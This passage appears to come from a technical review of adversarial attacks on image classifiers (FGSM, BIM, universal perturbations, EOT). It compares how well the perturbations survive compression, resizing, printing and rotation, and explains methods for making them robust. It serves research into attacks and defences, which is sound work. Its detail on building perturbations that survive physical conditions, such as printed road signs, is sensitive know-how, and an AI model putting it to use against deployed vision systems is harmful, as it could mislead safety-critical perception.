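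The figures are accuracies, so a low number means the attack succeeded. JPEG2000, a later format than JPEG, does not divide the image into blocks. Its smallest files were about 5 kilobytes.

Under light compression BIM was by far the better attack, since the network still labelled only 3.1% of BIM's images correctly. At 25 decibels this advantage had disappeared, because accuracy had risen by 44 percentage points under BIM, compared with 21 points under FGSM at ε = 10 and 5 points at ε = 20. As in the photograph experiment, BIM lost more effectiveness than FGSM did, but it started so far ahead that only fairly heavy compression cancelled its lead. The comparison is not exact, because no FGSM budget matched BIM's budget of 15.

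These three JPEG studies all used convolutional networks designed in the 2010s, so they don't show whether compression affects attacks on vision transformers in the same way.

### Resizing, cropping and rebuilding the image

Xie's group used random resizing as a defence before using it to strengthen attacks. The defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then adds black borders of random width to bring it to 331 × 331, which gives 12,528 possible results for each image. They tested it on 5,000 images that all of their networks labelled correctly, against attackers who did not know about the defence.

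| Attack on Inception v3 | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% |

Given these gains, at least 48% of the fooled images must have recovered at an FGSM budget of 2, and at least 29% at a budget of 10. Nearly all the images fooled by DeepFool or the Carlini and Wagner attack recovered. Enlarging the images from 330 × 330 to 331 × 331 pixels restored accuracy to 99.4% under DeepFool, but only to 51.0% under FGSM with a budget of 10.

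Xie and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks in general are fragile, but they did not test BIM, so their results do not establish that it is fragile too. Unlike DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, BIM does not look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested BIM in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They scaled the attacks so that each perturbation had about the same ℓ2 norm relative to the image. This matters because FGSM perturbations usually have a larger ℓ2 norm than BIM perturbations at equal ε.

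They tried five transformations on images attacked through ResNet-50:

- cutting out 30 random pieces of the image, enlarging each and averaging the network's predictions
- reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 3
- JPEG compression at quality 75
- total variation minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixel values and builds the smoothest image that roughly fits them
- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs

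Averaging over the cropped pieces worked best on an ordinary network, which then labelled 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly. With total variation minimisation or quilting, it labelled 30% to 40% correctly. Accuracy was much higher when Guo's group trained networks on images transformed in the same way.

FGSM and BIM had almost the same effect when their perturbations had equal ℓ2 norms. Guo's group computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 norm 6% of the image's, and tested them on four types of network trained for three combinations of transformations. Accuracy was higher under BIM than under FGSM in all twelve tests, but by only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. A ResNet-50 trained on quilted images, for example, scored 65.59% under BIM, 65.45% under FGSM and 70.07% without an attack. The defences removed most of the effect of both attacks, which left little room for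 a difference between them.

When the attacker had access to the specially trained networks and lacked only the transformation, accuracy was lower under BIM than under FGSM with cropping (43.9% against 49.5%) and quilting (33.2% against 39.6%), but higher with total variation minimisation (41.0% against 31.4%). These final accuracies depend on both how strong each attack was before the transformation and how well it survived, so they cannot be converted into destruction rates.

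### Printed signs at different distances

Kurakin's photographs all showed the print from about the same position, but a camera on a car approaching a road sign would photograph it from many distances. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They used a budget of 51, more than three times the largest in Kurakin's photograph experiment. They computed one set of perturbations on YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene, and another on a traffic sign classifier.

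| Attack | Detector, 0.5 m | Detector, 1.5 m | Classifier, 0.5 m | Classifier, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% | 70% | 22% |
| BIM | 32% | 86% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% | 90% | 100% |

The destruction rates in the table do not support a fixed ranking. On the detector, BIM survived much better than FGSM at 0.5 metres and about equally well at 1.5 metres. On the classifier, BIM survived slightly better up close, but FGSM survived far better at a distance.

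The last of these results is the weakest, because Lu's group printed only 30 signs for the classifier and the network recognised just 30% of the clean ones at 1.5 metres. The published percentages match counts of 2 out of 9 signs for FGSM and 6 out of 9 for BIM. The detector result at 0.5 metres is better evidence, since it fits a count of about 65 signs, and it goes against Kurakin's ranking. However, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on the detector wasted effort on changing outputs unrelated to the stop sign.

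Lu's group also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely mislabelled the perturbed signs. In one run, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. In the laboratory, the detector labelled one FGSM sign a toilet, but only from one angle at a distance of about 20 centimetres. Lu's group concluded that a car could overcome such errors by combining many frames. That conclusion applies to perturbations computed for a single view, the only kind they tested.

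### Evidence against the ranking

Two other studies seem to contradict the claim that FGSM survives image changes better than BIM. Both measured something other than the destruction rate.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, wanted to detect attacked images instead of labelling them correctly. Their program runs Inception v3 on an image and on a transformed copy, then measures how far the two sets of class probabilities differ. With p for the probabilities before the transformation and q for those after it, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

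D = Σ p · log(p / q)

The program reports an attack if D is above a threshold. The researchers chose each threshold on training images to balance missed attacks against false alarms, then tested it on 120 images per attack and 360 clean images. FGSM and BIM both had a budget of about 26.

| Transformation | FGSM images detected | BIM images detected | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by −10° | 74% | 58% | 90% |
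| Rotation by +10° | 78% | 52% | 87% |
| Rotation by −30° | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| Shift by one pixel each way | 78% | 32% | 91% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 70% | 17% | 88% |
| Removing the finest detail | 82% | 13% | 84% |
| Gaussian blur | 68% | 56% | 82% |
| Maximum filter | 71% | 88% | 79% |
| Minimum filter | 70% | 90% | 83% |

By this measure, most of the transformations disturbed FGSM images more often than BIM images. The exceptions were the maximum and minimum filters, which replace each pixel with the brightest or darkest one nearby.

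D measures how much the probabilities change, not whether the correct label returns. Suppose a network gives an attacked picture of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog". If a rotation by −10° changes these to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, D is 0.63. This is above the threshold of 0.586 for that rotation, so the program detects the attack, although the network now labels the dog a fox. If the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" instead go from 0.50 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.50, the correct label returns, but D is only 0.005 and the program misses the attack.

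In the same study, after a rotation of 20° in either direction, the program detected fewer BIM images than FGSM images, but the average value of D was higher for BIM, at about 3.3 compared with 2.7 for FGSM. Some BIM images must have changed a great deal and others hardly at all. Liu and colleagues do not report how many images of either kind regained their correct labels, so their results neither confirm nor refute Kurakin's ranking for rotation.

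In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) studied a defence that combines many networks, each trained on images transformed in a different way. They trained one network on ordinary MNIST digits and 14 others on digits shifted, flipped or rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees. They then computed perturbations on one network, with a budget of about 77, and counted how many of those that fooled it also fooled each of the other networks, which first applied their own transformation to the image.

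On average, 65.9% of the successful PGD perturbations from the ordinary network carried over, compared with 49.5% for FGSM. PGD also had a higher average than FGSM when Liao's group started from any of the other 14 networks. Perturbations from the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool carried over far less often, at 8.0% and 2.3%.

The result is consistent, but it combines two effects. To count as a success, a perturbation had to survive the transformation and also fool a different network, which had been trained on transformed digits. Kurakin's group used the same network throughout. MNIST digits are also much simpler than photographs, and a budget of 77 allows much larger changes than a budget of 16. Still, the experiment shows that a perturbation built in many small steps is not always fragile.

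The results show most clearly that FGSM perturbations survive better than BIM perturbations under blur, noise, heavy JPEG compression and photographing of prints, when both attacks use equal or similar ε on the same network. They do not support this ranking as a general rule for other measures, for object detectors, or for perturbations of equal ℓ2 norm.

### Universal patterns on images that change afterwards

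A transformation T can change either the whole perturbed image or only the universal perturbation. Usually the attacker adds the perturbation v to an image x and someone later transforms the result, so the classifier receives T(x + v). But if the attacker puts the perturbation on a camera lens as a transparent sticker, wear or misalignment may change the pattern without changing the scene. The classifier then receives x + T(v).

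Even simple changes have different effects when applied to the finished image and to the pattern alone. Halving the contrast of the finished image weakens the picture and the pattern equally, whereas halving the contrast of the pattern alone cuts a budget of 10 to 5. Rotating the finished image keeps the pattern aligned with the picture, while rotating only the pattern misaligns them.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) introduced GD-UAP, the method that overloads a network's internal layers, in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They also tested changes to the finished image, comparing patterns from the original universal algorithm with patterns from two versions of GD-UAP, one computed from random noise with the same average and range as real images and the other from real images. All the patterns had a budget of 10, and the network was GoogLeNet.

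| Change to the finished image | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original algorithm | Fooling rate, GD-UAP from noise | Fooling rate, GD-UAP from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.5% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Colour values cut to 3 bits | 63.2% | 69.6% | 61.3% | 72.3% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.5% | 42.6% | 51.2% | 61.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.2% | 31.4% | 41.8% | 44.6% |
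| Median filter | 51.8% | 37.0% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 58.1% | 32.8% | 35.6% | 32.7% |
| Total variation minimisation | 50.5% | 26.2% | 31.9% | 30.9% |
| Image quilting | 51.3% | 25.8% | 36.1% | 34.8% |
| Bilateral filter | 60.3% | 22.7% | 21.5% | 22.3% |

JPEG compression at quality 75 nearly halved the fooling rate of the original pattern and lowered accuracy on clean images by only about 2 percentage points. GD-UAP patterns survived JPEG better. The one computed from noise had a lower fooling rate than the original pattern before compression but a higher one afterward. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while keeping its strong edges, reduced the fooling rates of all three patterns more than JPEG did, but it lowered clean accuracy by 9 points.

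Mopuri and colleagues argue that image transformations are a poor defence because universal patterns still changed the labels of more than 45% of images under most defences. Their table supports this for the GD-UAP pattern computed from noise, which exceeded 45% under six of eleven defences, but not for the original algorithm's pattern, which exceeded 45% only against reductions in the number of bits per colour.

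Results also varied between networks. With the GD-UAP pattern computed from noise, JPEG at quality 50 reduced the fooling rate from 87.1% to 72.1% on CaffeNet and from 63.1% to 49.2% on VGG-16. The published rates for VGG-19 and ResNet-152 are the same with and without JPEG, at 64.7% and 37.3% respectively, which may be a copying error. The bilateral filter reduced the rate to between 21.5% and 35.8% on all six networks tested.

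These fooling rates are not directly comparable with destruction rates, because a fall in the fooling rate does not measure how many images the classifier labels correctly again.

### Universal patterns that change before the attacker adds them

In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) studied transformations applied only to the pattern. They say standard universal patterns are unlikely to still work after such a change, because the pattern has to combine with the image precisely. They therefore looked for patterns that keep working across a range of transformations.

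Under their definition, a pattern is robust if most of its transformed versions each change the labels of more than a chosen share γ of images. The range of transformations might include, for example, all rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with enlargements of up to a factor of two.

To find such a pattern u, their algorithm, RobustUAP, raises the average loss over both images and transformations:

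maximise the average of J(x + T(u), label(x)) over images x and transformations T, with ‖u‖ₚ ≤ ε

Each update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and draw a random set of transformations.
2. Estimate the share of these transformations under which the current pattern succeeds on the batch. If the share is high enough, go to the next batch.
3. Otherwise, take small gradient-sign steps that raise the average loss, until the share is high enough.
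4. Project the pattern back to the budget.

The number of transformations comes from a standard bound on sampling errors. To estimate the true share to within ψ, with a probability of at least 1 − φ, the algorithm needs

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

Xu and Singh set both ψ and φ to 0.05, which gives ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 738 transformations. The guarantee held in their tests with random noise. They do not claim it for combinations of rotation, scaling and similar changes, because these do not meet the theorem's conditions.

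They computed patterns from 2,000 images and tested them on 1,000 others, using Inception v3 for ImageNet and VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. They limited the patterns' ℓ2 norms to 100 for ImageNet and 10 for CIFAR-10, measured on each network's own input scale, so these limits do not convert simply to the 0 to 255 scale. The transformations combined rotation, scaling, shearing, shifting, and changes in brightness and contrast.

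Xu and Singh compared RobustUAP's patterns with those from the original universal algorithm and from two simpler methods that train on random transformations. The 2024 conference version of *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that RobustUAP's patterns were up to 23% more robust than these baselines, though the typical gain was smaller. Patterns trained on a general set of spatial, colour and frequency changes also worked under transformations not used in training, including fog and JPEG compression.

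All of these tests were digital, because Xu and Singh did not have the equipment to print detailed transparent stickers. The tests also provide little evidence about photographs or compressed uploads, in which the picture changes as well as the pattern.

### Results by attack and transformation

None of these studies tested R-FGSM, so its place in the ranking is unknown. Kurakin's group ran the photograph experiment before Tramèr's group introduced the attack. R-FGSM's smaller first-order gain suggests that it would survive less well than FGSM. None of the studies compared universal patterns with FGSM or BIM under the same conditions.

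The table collects the main results. Arrows separate the values before and after the transformation, and a dash means the study did not test the attack. Rows use different measures, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Transformation | Study and measure | FGSM | BIM | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print and photograph, ε = 16 | Kurakin and colleagues, destruction rate, average case | 12.5% | 40.4% | – |
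| Brightness or contrast, ε = 16 | Kurakin and colleagues, destruction rate | under 5% | under 5% | – |
| Light JPEG (31 decibels) | Aydemir and colleagues, accuracy | 24.4% → 26.0% (ε = 10) | 1.6% → 3.1% (ε = 15) | – |
| Heavier JPEG (25 decibels) | Aydemir and colleagues, accuracy | 24.4% → 45.7% (ε = 10) | 1.6% → 45.2% (ε = 15) | – |
| JPEG, quality 75, ε = 10 | Mopuri and colleagues, fooling rate, original algorithm | – | – | 78.5% → 42.6% |
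| Bilateral filter, ε = 10 | Mopuri and colleagues, fooling rate, original algorithm | – | – | 78.5% → 22.7% |
| Random resizing and borders, ε = 10 | Xie and colleagues, accuracy | 33.0% → 52.4% | – | – |
| Quilting, equal ℓ2 norm | Guo and colleagues, accuracy of a network trained on quilted images | 65.45% | 65.59% | – |
| Printed sign at 0.5 m, ε = 51 | Lu and colleagues, destruction rate on a detector | 78% | 32% | – |
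| Printed sign at 1.5 m, ε = 51 | Lu and colleagues, destruction rate on a detector | 82% | 86% | – |
| Rotation by −10°, ε = 26 | Liu and colleagues, share of attacks detected | 74% | 58% | – |
| Shifts, flips and quarter turns, ε = 77 | Liao and colleagues, share that also fools networks trained on them | 49.5% | 65.9% (PGD) | – |

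## Why some perturbations survive image changes better than others

In most tests with blur, noise, compression and photographs, FGSM perturbations kept their effect better than BIM perturbations with the same budget. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the perturbation's shape, its size and which images the experimenters count. A simple model of how a transformation changes a perturbation helps to separate these explanations.

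### A first-order model

In a linear transformation, each pixel of the new image is a weighted sum of pixels in the old one. Apart from rounding and clipping, blurring, shifting, rotating and resizing are all linear. If T is linear, then T(x + δ) = Tx + Tδ, and the first-order approximation gives

J(T(x + δ), y) ≈ J(Tx, y) + ∇J(Tx, y) · Tδ

The last term is the perturbation's effect after the transformation. It is the dot product of the gradient at the transformed image and the transformed perturbation, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A transformation can weaken this effect by changing the perturbation, the gradient or both.

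As an example, two images each consist of a row of eight grey pixels, joined at the ends so that each pixel has two neighbours. The gradient alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 in the first image. In the second, it is +0.01 for the first four pixels and −0.01 for the last four. With a budget of 8 per pixel, FGSM raises the loss by 8 × 8 × 0.01 = 0.64 in both. The table shows what is left of this increase after a blur, which replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, and after a shift of one pixel to the right. It assumes that the gradient stays the same.

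| | Alternating pattern | Broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8) | (8, 8, 8, 8, −8, −8, −8, −8) |
| Rise in loss | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Perturbation after the blur | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 8, 8, 4, −4, −8, −8, −4) |
| Rise in loss | 0 | 0.48 |
| Perturbation after the shift | (−8, 8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8, 8) | (−8, 8, 8, 8, 8, −8, −8, −8) |
| Rise in loss | −0.64 | 0.32 |

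Both patterns start with the same budget and ℓ2 norm. The blur erases the alternating pattern but leaves three quarters of the broad pattern's effect. The shift reverses the alternating pattern, which then lowers the classifier's loss.

The assumption of a fixed gradient suits a perturbation that moves while the image stays still. If the whole image shifts and the network responds in exactly the same way at the new position, the gradient shifts too and the perturbation keeps its full effect. Real networks usually fall between these two cases. Changing the brightness by adding a constant to every pixel leaves the perturbation intact, and changing the contrast scales the image and the perturbation together. This is consistent with the low destruction rates for both changes.

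Whether the correct label returns also depends on how much effect the perturbation had to spare. Suppose that on the clean image the true class's score, before softmax, leads the wrong class's score by m, and that the perturbation moves this gap by G in favour of the wrong class. If the transformation preserves a share r of that movement and does not affect m, the wrong label survives when

rG > m, or r > m/G

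Overfitting and fine spatial detail would lower r. Perturbations that are larger or go further past the boundary have a higher G. Images that are easy to attack have a low m.

### Fitting exact pixels and one network

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks are more fragile because their perturbations are subtler. In their explanation, these attacks reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", small changes that work only in exact combination, and photographing the image destroys these combinations. In 2017, Xie and colleagues reasoned that if iterative perturbations transfer poorly to other networks, resizing, padding or compression would probably break them too. In 2018, Xie and colleagues described FGSM as underfitting the source network and BIM as overfitting it.

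If this is right, attacks that transfer badly should also be fragile, and an iterative attack's most confident successes should be the most fragile. The results from Kurakin's photographs fit both predictions. The least-likely-class method, which transfers worst, had the highest destruction rates. Choosing only confident successes raised BIM's destruction rate but lowered FGSM's.

But iterative attacks sometimes transfer better than FGSM. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared FGSM with five steps of BIM on 30 pairs of ImageNet networks, computing perturbations with a budget of 15 on the first network and testing them on the second. BIM fooled the second network more often in 22 pairs. For example, BIM perturbations computed on DenseNet-161 fooled DenseNet-121 on 78.5% of images, compared with 43.4% for FGSM. In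 the other eight pairs, the first network was a VGG and the second had a different design.

Wu's group changed pixel values in steps of 5, while Kurakin's used steps of 1. With steps of 5, a pixel value can reach the limit in three moves, so Wu's BIM perturbations were probably larger than Kurakin's. This difference in size may explain some of what looks like overfitting.

### The size of the perturbation

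FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while BIM changes many by less. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the difference on one photograph of peppers. FGSM raised a measure of fine-scale variation to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its value for the clean image. BIM (called PGD in the paper) raised it to only 1.9 to 2.2 times that value, although it made the classifier assign a wrong label with almost complete confidence.

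If FGSM's perturbations survive image changes better because they are larger, that advantage should disappear when the attacks' perturbations have equal ℓ2 norms. It nearly did in tests by Guo and colleagues, but their defences worked so well against both attacks that there was little room for a difference.

Kurakin's figures allow a rough check of whether size alone explains the gap between BIM and FGSM. BIM's destruction rate at a budget of 16 falls between FGSM's rates at budgets of 8 and 4, so BIM's perturbations would need an ℓ2 norm between a quarter and a half of FGSM's at the same budget. BIM took 20 steps of 1 in this experiment. A pixel value that moved up or down at random each time would typically end about √20 ≈ 4.5 from its original value, or 28% of the limit, while one that always moved the same way would reach the limit. Size alone could therefore explain the gap only if a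 large share of BIM's steps cancelled out. Kurakin's group did not report the norms, so this is possible but unconfirmed.

Perturbation size also doesn't obviously explain why the BIM images that fooled the classifier most confidently were the least likely to survive image changes, since BIM used the same budget and number of steps for them as for the others.

### Spatial frequency and coarseness

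The spatial frequency of a pattern is how rapidly it alternates across the image. The alternating row has the highest frequency a row of pixels can have, while the broad pattern consists mainly of low frequencies. Blur and JPEG compression mostly remove high frequencies, so coarser perturbations should survive better.

Several studies suggest that adversarial perturbations can include low frequencies as well as high ones, contrary to a common belief, so removing fine detail may not remove the attack. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that PGD perturbations of an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, whereas natural images are mostly low-frequency. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the perturbations were mainly low-frequency. The ordinary network was also sensitive to added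 patterns at all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who expects JPEG compression can therefore look for a perturbation among the frequencies that JPEG keeps.

The frequencies a perturbation uses also depend on the training images. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that PGD perturbations tended towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but towards low and middle ones on ImageNet. When they trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest frequency band removed, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet, so networks trained on ImageNet depend much more on low frequencies.

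*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that perturbations match the frequencies to which the attacked network is most sensitive, and that these vary with the dataset, the training method and the network's design. It finds that ordinary ImageNet networks are most sensitive to medium and high frequencies, which are higher than those Maiya's group found. Maiya's group measured frequency differently, using JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks, in which even the lower bands can hold fairly fine detail. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also reports that the dataset and the network both affect the result.

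Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, used wavelets (short wave patterns) to split images into frequency bands. They compared clean images with their FGSM and PGD versions in each band and found the lowest similarity in the finer parts of otherwise coarse bands. But a perturbation lowers similarity most where the clean image contains little, so this measure does not show where most of the perturbation lies.

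None of these studies shows that FGSM perturbations are coarser than BIM perturbations. The peppers photograph suggests that FGSM adds more fine detail in total, although that may only be because its perturbation is larger. Maiya's group points out that the sign function also creates some fine detail. It turns a gradient that rises and falls smoothly, such as (0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01), into two flat blocks with sharp edges. When Kurakin's group called iterative perturbations "finer", they may have meant fainter changes rather than higher frequencies.

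People may also misjudge a perturbation's frequency by eye. In their report on the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues noted that perturbations look like high-frequency noise, but blurring them often reveals substantial low-frequency components.

An attacker can still choose which frequencies a perturbation uses. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) describes versions of FGSM and BIM that mask selected frequencies while computing the perturbation. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested how such a restriction affects the success rate of PGD, with a budget of 8 and 400 examples, on models that answer questions about images. The success rate was 81.25% with no restriction, 79.0% with only low frequencies and 82.25% with only high ones. An attacker could therefore have avoided fine detail on these models and succeeded almost as often.

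*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on coarseness. The study applied JPEG compression to pictures of cats that four attacks had caused a classifier to label as dogs. The attacks use the network's output probabilities instead of its gradient. ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, estimates a gradient from those probabilities and blurs it before each update. Square Attack changes large squares. SimBA changes individual pixel values, and SimBA-DCT changes individual wave patterns, mainly low-frequency ones. All four had a budget of about 26. An image counted as surviving if compression lowered the probability of "dog" by less than 0.05.

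| Attack | Survived JPEG | Lost less than 0.3 in probability |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 89.33% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 26.67% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 4.00% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 4.67% |

Panebianco's group thinks ECLIPSE and Square Attack probably did better because their perturbations are coarser. SimBA-DCT doesn't fit this explanation well, because its perturbations are mainly low-frequency but survived least often. The group also did not match the attacks' ℓ2 norms, and Square Attack changes whole regions by large amounts. Coarseness probably helps perturbations survive JPEG compression, but this experiment does not separate its effect from that of perturbation size.

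### Distance past the boundary

An attack can lose most of its effect and still succeed if it pushed the image far enough past the decision boundary. Suppose the true class leads by m = 4 and the perturbation reduces that lead by G. DeepFool stops just past the boundary. If it enlarges its perturbation by a factor of 1.02, G is 4.08, and the wrong label survives only if the transformation preserves more than 98% of the effect. That threshold falls to about 67% if FGSM reaches G = 6, and to 20% if BIM reaches G = 20.

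This explanation fits attacks that seek the smallest change well, such as DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which random resizing almost completely undid. It also fits BIM's strong results under light JPEG compression.

BIM is more fragile than FGSM in photographs, even though BIM and the least-likely-class method usually produce wrong labels with high confidence, which should help them survive. Their perturbations must therefore lose a much larger share of their effect than FGSM's. In the example, suppose photographing preserved 80% of FGSM's effect and 15% of BIM's. FGSM's effect would fall from 6 to 4.8, still above the 4 needed to keep the wrong label, and BIM's would fall from 20 to 3, which is too small.

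### Counting different images

The destruction rate counts only images on which the attack fooled the classifier. FGSM succeeds on fewer images than BIM, probably those on which the classifier only slightly favored the true class. The wrong label is more likely to survive changes to such images, so FGSM could look more durable just because it succeeds on easier images. In that case, counting only images on which both attacks succeeded should shrink the gap in their destruction rates.

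No one has published that comparison for Kurakin's photographs, but the accuracies limit how much it could matter. At a budget of 16, FGSM fooled the network on at least 50 of the 87 images it had labelled correctly (57%), and BIM on at least 54 of 83 (65%). If the two random samples were equally difficult and BIM can fool the network on every image that FGSM can, about 12% of BIM's successes were on images too hard for FGSM. Even if all of these recovered, and the rest recovered at FGSM's rate of 12.5%, BIM's destruction rate would be 23%, compared with the measured 40.4%.

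Another check is to include images on which the attack failed before the transformation. Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16. They measured success on all images that the network labelled correctly after the same transformation without an attack. With no rotation, FGSM succeeded on 79.9% of these images and PGD on 100%. After a rotation of −30 degrees, FGSM succeeded on 72.6% and PGD on 60.0%. Both attacks were tested on the same images, so selection cannot have reversed their order.

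### Predictions for R-FGSM and universal perturbations

R-FGSM uses half its budget on the random step, so its first-order gain is half of FGSM's. A linear transformation does not change this ratio, because the random part contributes nothing on average before or after it. R-FGSM should therefore keep about the same share of its effect as FGSM, but that effect is smaller to begin with, so it should survive about as well as FGSM with half the budget. In Kurakin's photographs, halving FGSM's budget from 16 to 8 raised the destruction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, so about a third is a reasonable guess for R-FGSM at 16.

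This prediction is untested, and the model may underestimate R-FGSM's effect. R-FGSM makes ordinary networks misclassify more images than FGSM does, so its real effect must often be more than half of FGSM's.

Universal perturbations have to work on many images, so they cannot depend on the exact pixel values of any one image. This should protect them from small changes in what the image shows. But averaging over images does not average over shifts or rotations. If the gradients of a thousand photographs alternate in sign in the same way at the same pixels, their average also alternates, and shifting the pattern by one pixel still reverses its signs.

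The model therefore predicts that a standard universal pattern will lose much less of its effect when it is added to a new picture than when it is shifted or rotated. No experiment has compared the two directly. But fooling rates drop under JPEG compression, which shows that a pattern can work on most images and still be fragile, and Xu and Singh had to train on transformations to make their patterns robust.

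### Putting transformations into the attack

Researchers have tested whether repeated steps always produce fragile perturbations by keeping the steps and changing the attack's objective. If repeated steps always had this effect, the perturbations would be fragile whatever the objective.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range of transformations, such as all the angles and lighting conditions in which a camera might photograph an object. The attack then looks for an image x′ that succeeds on average over that range. For a target label t, it aims to

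maximise the average over T of log p(t | T(x′)) − λ‖LAB(T(x′)) − LAB(T(x))‖₂

The first term rewards a high probability for the target after the transformation. The second penalises visible differences, measured in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look like roughly equal differences to people. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

At each step, the program draws new random transformations, computes the gradient through them and updates the image. In the eight-pixel example, suppose no shift and a one-pixel shift are equally likely. The gradients for the alternating pattern then average to zero at every pixel, so the updates don't favor that pattern. For the broad pattern, the average gradient is zero at only two of the eight pixels.

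The method also works for solid objects. The attacker changes the object's surface colours, and the transformation renders the object from a random viewpoint. For a given viewpoint, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, which makes the gradient easy to compute. For printed objects, Athalye's group also included camera noise, lighting and printer colour errors in the transformation.

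They attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels:

| Test | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated objects, 100 random views each | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle with target "rifle", 100 photos | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball with target "espresso", 100 photos | 59% | 31% | 10% |

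The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The attacks on them were targeted and computed in many steps, like the least-likely-class method that proved so fragile in Kurakin's photographs. But EOT sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and Athalye's group notes that a wider range of transformations usually requires a larger one. The average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times greater for simulated objects than for flat images. Some of EOT's durability may therefore come from its larger perturbations.

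Wu's group kept the budget fixed and averaged over random noise instead. They argued that a network's gradient fluctuates sharply from one point to the next, and that these fluctuations are specific to the network. Their variance-reduced attack replaces the gradient in each BIM step with an average over m noisy copies of the image:

(1/m) Σ ∇J(xₖ + ξᵢ, y)

Each ξᵢ is random noise, with a standard deviation of 15 in most tests. The noise smooths the loss as a function of the image; it does not blur the perturbation. Too little noise leaves the fluctuations in place, and too much gives a poor estimate of the gradient near the image.

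Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 15 and used 100 gradient computations per image. When images made using DenseNet-121 were tested on ResNet-152, the ordinary attack succeeded 50.1% of the time and the new one 80.6%. From VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, the rates were 24.1% and 49.2%. The ordinary attack took 100 steps of 1 and the new one took five steps of 5, so the difference in step size could have contributed to the improvement. But the new attack also did better on CIFAR-10 when both took five steps of 4, raising the success rate from 85.9% to 97.6% for images made using ResNet-20 and tested on a DenseNet.

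Wu's group then measured destruction rates for perturbations computed on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-34. The variance-reduced perturbations survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than the ordinary ones, even though they were designed to withstand only noise. This supports the idea that ordinary attacks produce perturbations fitted to exact pixel values, and that reducing this fit helps them survive several kinds of image change.

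Xiang's group built shifts, rotations and changes of scale into the gradient. EOT has to compute a gradient for every transformed copy of the image, while their method computes one gradient at the current image and averages shifted copies of that gradient, giving larger shifts less weight. This is the same as blurring the gradient. For rotation and scaling, they redraw the gradient in polar coordinates, which describe each point by its distance and angle from the centre. A rotation then becomes a sideways shift and a small change of scale becomes approximately a shift outwards or inwards, so a second blur averages over both. This method assumes that the gradient changes smoothly and that the transformations are small.

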